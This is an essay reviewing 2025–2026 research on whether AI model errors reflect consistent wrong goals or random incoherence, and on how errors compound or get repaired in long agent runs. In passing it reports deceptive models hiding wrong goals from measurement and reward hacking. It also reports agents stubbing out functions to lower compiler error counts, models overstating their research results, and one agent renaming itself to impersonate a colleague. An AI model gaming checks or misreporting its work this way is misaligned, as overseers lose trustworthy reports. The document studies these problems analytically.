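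Whether a biased model has a wrong target or has stalled matters for the question of wrong goals, and a recovery test could distinguish the two cases. The bias would look the same in both until the model was pushed. After the push, a model with a wrong target would return to the wrong point, while a stalled model would stay where the push left it.

### Does variance accumulate over a run?

Hägele and colleagues suggest that error-incoherence rises with length because variance typically accumulates unless something corrects it. We can check this with the error recursion from the discussion of contraction, in which a fraction a of the error survives each step and every run receives the same push b plus its own noise. If the runs start without error and b is not zero, the variance's share of the mean squared error falls at every step for any positive a. This includes the case without correction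 (a = 1), where the squared bias outgrows the variance. Accumulation alone would therefore make error-incoherence fall with length, whereas the group found that it rises.

If each run has its own constant push in addition to the shared one, the variance's share of the error levels off but doesn't rise. The share can rise if the pushes wander during an uncorrected run, because the variance then grows as t³.

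Something like this may happen in agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that errors at different steps are positively correlated because "a confused agent tends to stay confused", though it presents this as an expectation, not a measurement. Agents also seem to be poor at correcting their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents failed to recover and solve the task in 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

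The share can also rise because correction is working. Suppose every run starts with the same error of 10, a is 0.9, there is no constant push, and the noise has variance 1.

| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 10 | 12 | 4.6 | 28% |
| 50 | 0.003 | 5.3 | 99.9% |

The total error falls from 82 to 5.3, and nearly all that remains is noise. The imitation experiment may partly follow this pattern, because its runs start away from the minimum and move toward it.

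The recursion is only a loose guide for the language models. Hägele et al. mostly compared completed short rollouts with completed long ones, often on different questions, rather than following the error step by step. Long tasks may simply have a smaller consistent error relative to their noise from the beginning.

### Tests of newer models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents on 165 general research tasks (GAIA) and 26 customer service tasks (τ-bench), five times each. For a task that a model solves in a share p of its runs, the score for consistency is

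(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36.

All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs differ. But a model that fails a task every time also gets a perfect consistency score on that task, so some of the smaller models' consistency may come from repeated failure.

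In their results, consistency typically rose or fell steadily across the three difficulty levels of the research tasks, depending on the model, so there was no general decline on harder tasks. The group did not separate bias from variance, which makes this a related test rather than a replication. Still, the results suggest that the pattern from 2025 may depend on the measure or the task.

In their main experiment, Graham's group instead measured how often a model contradicts itself without a good reason. They wrote 175 short questions that were meant to have one clear reading and to matter enough that the choice of answer should not be arbitrary. One was whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions.

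Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, held the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question on average. Graham and colleagues infer that ambiguity and indifference may explain part of the inconsistency that others have reported. A possible example comes from the 2025 experiments, where Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two options in almost every sample, as it might if it had no real preference. Hägele's group chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

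The 175 questions need only short answers, however, so they reveal little about how consistent the same models are after hours of work.

### What the results say about a wrong goal

In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. David Johnston gives the best argument for this in a comment on RobertM's critique. A very capable system with a wrong objective would identify the action that best served that objective and usually take it, so its failures would be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore evidence against the existence of such a system. Johnston still regards the experiments as extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

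That seems about right, partly because bias on these benchmarks is a poor measure of whether a model has the wrong goal. A model that always picks option C on a chemistry question may just have learned a false fact. The benchmarks can also miss a wrong goal that a model hides. RobertM objects that a deceptive model would look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein answers that deception counts as bias, because a deceptive model consistently achieves an outcome that its makers don't want. Both can be right, since the bias would appear only in situations where the model acts on its hidden aim, and a science exam is unlikely to be one of them.

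The experiments also leave out goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they expect it to dominate, because greater capability reduces variance and the first kind of bias but doesn't correct a badly chosen objective. They therefore advise worrying relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way developers score it.

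Graham's group tested deliberately mistrained models. One had been trained to write insecure code, which other researchers have found to cause misbehavior in unrelated areas. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. It described itself as seeking power in one answer and as breaking rules to make the world better in another. This looks much more like a hot mess than a stable wrong goal. But the training was crude, and it had also reduced the model's accuracy on school math problems from 94% to 78%. In two other models, trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored normal consistency.

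Sohl-Dickstein argues that even if a model with high error-incoherence pursues a goal it was not trained for, that goal will not stay the same across copies of the model or over time. The measure supports the claim about copies better than the claim about time, because it compares separate runs. Suppose each run of an agent settles on its own wrong goal in the first minute and pursues it steadily for a week. If the goals differ enough that their effects cancel on average, error-incoherence is 100%, even though each run is consistent from start to finish. In its first reply on LessWrong, the group acknowledged that it had not studied whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another.

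## What keeps a long agent run on course?

A single agent run can now last for days and take thousands of steps. A well-known argument holds that such runs are bound to fail because errors compound. If each step has a probability e of an error that nothing later can repair, the probability of getting through T steps without one is

(1 − e)^T

If each step has probability e of an error, a run of T steps has a (1 − e)^T chance of containing none. With e = 0.001, that chance is 37% for T = 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000 for T = 10,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits the most cited version of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and lists its three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired.

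By the same formula, the chance of success falls below one half after 69 steps when e = 0.01, but only after 693 steps when e = 0.001. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

### If errors can be repaired

Suppose instead that a run that has gone off course gets back on course with probability r at each step. If p is the probability of being off course, then

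p_next = (1 − r)p + e(1 − p)

and p settles at

p = e/(e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this is about 1%, so the run has a 99% probability of being on course after 1,000 steps, and also after a million. Each step multiplies the gap between p and its final value by 1 − e − r, as in a contracting map.

Real runs probably contain both kinds of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a contaminated run can either recover or fail for good. If 3% of clean runs become contaminated at each step, 5% of contaminated runs fail for good, and none recover, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If 25% of contaminated runs recover at each step, about six in ten survive. Survival still falls exponentially, because one contamination in six ends in permanent failure, but it takes about 150 steps to halve.

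### Telling the two models apart

The two models' predictions differ most for long tasks, where the success rate falls toward zero if errors are permanent and levels off if they can be repaired. Miranda proposes fitting both models to success rates on tasks of different lengths. This is difficult because long tasks also differ from short ones in other ways.

The philosopher Toby Ord first suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he adopted a declining rate instead, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton had found a declining rate for every model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this kind of data cannot show that the rate declines within a task. Suppose an agent fails at 1% per minute on half of all tasks and at 0.1% per minute on the other half. For very short tasks,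 the average failure rate is 0.55% per minute. At 500 minutes, nearly all the runs that have not yet failed are on the easier tasks, so the average is only 0.11% per minute, even though the rate is constant within each task.

Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is at least two hours long, and if the rate rises, it is at most two hours long. In one release of data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, the matching task was shorter than a constant rate predicts for all five leading AI models. This suggests a rising failure rate, which fits neither model above. But the result from a later release depends on how METR obtained the human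 task times, and Zhao lists several assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Running the same task at several lengths would give more convincing evidence.

Another approach is to look at what happens right after an error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, human annotators labeled each step of an agent's run as correct or incorrect. In software tasks, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps after a wrong one. If we read these as e and 1 − r, then r is about 0.6 and only 5% of steps are wrong in the long run. But a correct step does not mean the run is back on course, since an agent can, for example, accurately summarize the wrong data. In 84% of the failed runs, the last step was correct.

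*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) counts repairs directly in 50 failed runs. Annotators found 381 errors, including one in each run that they judged decisive. The agents later repaired 205 of these errors, or 54%. So most errors seem to fit the second model, while a few behave like the permanent errors of the first. The repair rate is probably higher in successful runs, which the sample doesn't include.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

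Language models first learn by imitating text, and imitation learning theory describes how a learner's small errors add up. The learner's mistakes can take it to states that the expert it imitates never visited, where its training is of little help.

For discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, the damage is limited. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with proving that the total error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. The reason is simple. Suppose the learner leaves the expert's course with probability at most e at each step, and every step off course costs 1. Leaving at step t costs at most T − t + 1, so the expected cost is at most

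e(T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of e = 0.001 per step and a run of T = 1,000 steps, the bound is about 500 steps off course, compared with one step if the learner always recovered immediately. The probability of a perfect run can fall exponentially with T while the expected number of steps off course grows only as T². Simchowitz and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that training with the log-loss, the usual choice for text, can remove the effect of run length in some settings.

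Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitating an expert can fail much more badly when actions are continuous, such as the forces a robot applies. Even if the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with and without the expert's control, on some problems a learner with a smooth, deterministic policy makes errors that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

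Imitating an expert can make a stable system unstable. Suppose a one-dimensional state x halves at every step if left alone, and the expert does nothing. The expert's data then consist almost entirely of states near zero. A learner that adds 0.6x at each step fits these data almost perfectly, because 0.6x is close to the expert's action of zero when x is small. But under the learner's control, x grows by 10% per step, so a deviation of 0.001 reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

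The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data. The right control for each destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would be safe for both, but it would not imitate the expert, so any learner that imitates well destabilizes one of them. In a simulation, applying no control or random control led to smaller long-run errors than any of the learned policies. Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time reduced the problem, and they prove that a sufficiently varied set of demonstrations does too. If the system is already unstable without control, no method that learns only from demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth in error.

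The exponential result does not apply to text, because a language model chooses among discrete tokens. It matters more when a model must set continuous quantities.

### Errors in the context

The simple formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total did not count against later turns.

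Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the context so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the context contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect at that turn when the context had no errors, but errors still made them less accurate. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way.

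Errors in an agent's context make further errors more likely, and the strength of this positive feedback determines whether the error rate levels off. Suppose the base error rate is 1%, and each percentage point of errors in the context adds half a point. The error rate then settles at 2%. If each point adds a full point or more, the rate keeps rising.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the context also helped, but asking a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem. The models were from 2025, and the task was very simple.

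The closest tests from 2026 use realistic tasks, but they only observe errors rather than insert them. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. After a non-canonical call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be non-canonical too. When the same model attempted the same task, its successful and failed runs used similar tools through the first half and differed clearly only near the end. This looks more like gradual drift than one fatal mistake.

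The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% in software tasks also looks like self-conditioning, but Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that differences in task difficulty may explain part of such patterns. Suppose agents get 1% of steps wrong on nine tasks out of ten and 50% wrong on the tenth, and no error affects later steps. They would then get 3.6% of steps wrong after a correct step and 43% after a wrong one, so differences in difficulty alone could produce nearly the whole jump. Lee's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because it controls for the model and the task. Repeating the experiment by Sinha and colleagues on current reasoning models would be better still.

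### Feedback from outside the model

Whatever causes errors, r depends heavily on what can expose them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information, and sometimes make it worse. Correction based on external checks works better. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, though the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

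An agent also has to use the feedback it gets. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs with the help of a language model. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. They describe one agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, which in dynamical systems terms is an equilibrium far from its goal.

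A verifier combined with restarts can remove the exponential dependence on job length. For a job of 10,000 steps with an error probability of e = 0.001 per step, an agent that starts over after every failure needs about 22,000 attempts on average. If a verifier instead checks the work after every 100 steps, and the agent repeats only the last 100 when they contain an error, each part succeeds 90% of the time and the whole job takes about 11,000 steps.

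This depends on a good verifier. If it misses one faulty part in ten, the finished job is correct only about 35% of the time. Repeating a part must also give the agent a real chance of a different result. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

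Restarting some runs or choosing among finished ones can still help, though neither method repairs a run in progress. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the least canonical tool use, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. This requires knowing which tools successful runs use. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, a small model trained to find mistakes picked the best of several finished runs, which raised success on one set of computer tasks from 82% to 90%.

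These kinds of feedback differ in whether they supply a quantity that falls as the work proceeds:

| Feedback | Information | Quantity that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier for finished work | Right or wrong | None during the work |
| Verifier for each part of a fixed plan | Whether the latest part is right | Parts left, if finished parts stay valid |
| Test suite | Which tests fail | Failing tests, at best on average |
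| Search engine or calculator | New facts | None |
| Restart | None | None, and the remaining work jumps back up |

Only the fixed plan gives steady progress in the strict sense. A test suite usually gives a drift condition at best.

### A stability theorem for agents

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, offer a more general guarantee. They consider an AI agent that controls a physical system and can adjust its controller, switch to another one, call tools, rearrange its workflow and change its goals. Their main theorem assumes that each arrangement has a Lyapunov function that falls at a relative rate of at least γ while the settings stay fixed. Everything else the agent does uses up part of γ:

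γ > a + g + d + (ln ν₁)/τ₁ + (ln ν₂)/τ₂

Here a, g and d are upper bounds on how much adjustments, goal changes and delays, respectively, can slow the function's decrease. Each switch between controllers can multiply the function by at most ν₁, and the average time between switches is at least τ₁. The last term accounts for workflow changes in the same way. If the inequality holds, the state converges exponentially to its target. Eslami and Yu call this a "stability budget".

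For example, suppose γ = 1, the first three terms add up to 0.5, and the workflow is fixed. If a switch can double the function, switches must be more than about 1.4 units of time apart on average, so that the function falls enough between them to offset the increases.

The theorem assumes that the system makes progress under every fixed arrangement and shows how much interference can occur without stopping that progress. An engineer who already has the Lyapunov functions can use this result, but it does not help in finding them.

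Two of the assumptions also conflict if they have to hold for every starting state. The function must be positive whenever any adjustable setting differs from its target, and it must keep falling while those settings stay fixed. But when the settings are fixed off target, the function's minimum is above zero, and it cannot fall from there. A simpler theorem in the same paper, which covers only adjustment and switching, avoids this conflict because its function measures only the physical state.

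Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the required bounds may be hard to verify for large language models. Their simulations use small systems with simple switching rules in place of a language model. For an agent that writes software, the state would include all the text in its context and all its files. Nobody has a suitable Lyapunov function for that state, and it can't converge while the context keeps growing.

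Engineers can enforce some of the assumptions instead of verifying them. If a language model can choose only from a fixed list of controllers, engineers can certify each controller with standard methods, and an ordinary program can limit how often the model switches. This seems practical for a heating plant or a simple robot, but it does not extend to open-ended work, where choosing the next action is the hard part.

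### Long runs in 2026

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a long run that succeeded. Bun is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time translated its 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days, while Sumner, who works at Anthropic, supervised. They made 6,778 commits, or saved sets of changes. If each commit had carried a 0.1% risk of an irreparable error, the chance of success would have been about 0.1%.

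The agents made many errors, but feedback exposed most of them. The compiler, which checks code before it can run, reported about 16,000 errors at one stage, and the agents worked through the list. They then turned to the test suite, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning. This would also limit self-conditioning, although Sumner's stated reason was to avoid an author's bias toward its own code.

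Progress was uneven. The 16,000 errors appeared only after the agents had resolved circular dependencies in the code, so the higher count was a sign of progress. Builds that had passed all their tests later failed again. At one point, the agents removed compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins, which lowered the count but didn't bring the program closer to working. Sumner stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions. The complete test suite also missed 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. The agents had good measures, but a person had to notice when one no longer reflected progress toward the goal.

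Mathematical results can be checked even more strictly. Live Science reported in September 2026, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit, but a computer has checked the proof. The result shows that long, error-prone work by many agents can end in a correct answer. Individual agents may not have made steady progress, though, because a search can discard any number of failed attempts.

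Models did less well at AI research itself in a test that Epoch AI reported in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026). Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. The models could measure how well each attempt worked, but an experiment can show that a method is poor without suggesting a better one, so a lack of feedback probably doesn't fully explain their poor performance.

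Staying on course can also be a problem when the agent's aim is not the intended one. In "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026), METR found that many agents had pursued the same unintended aim.
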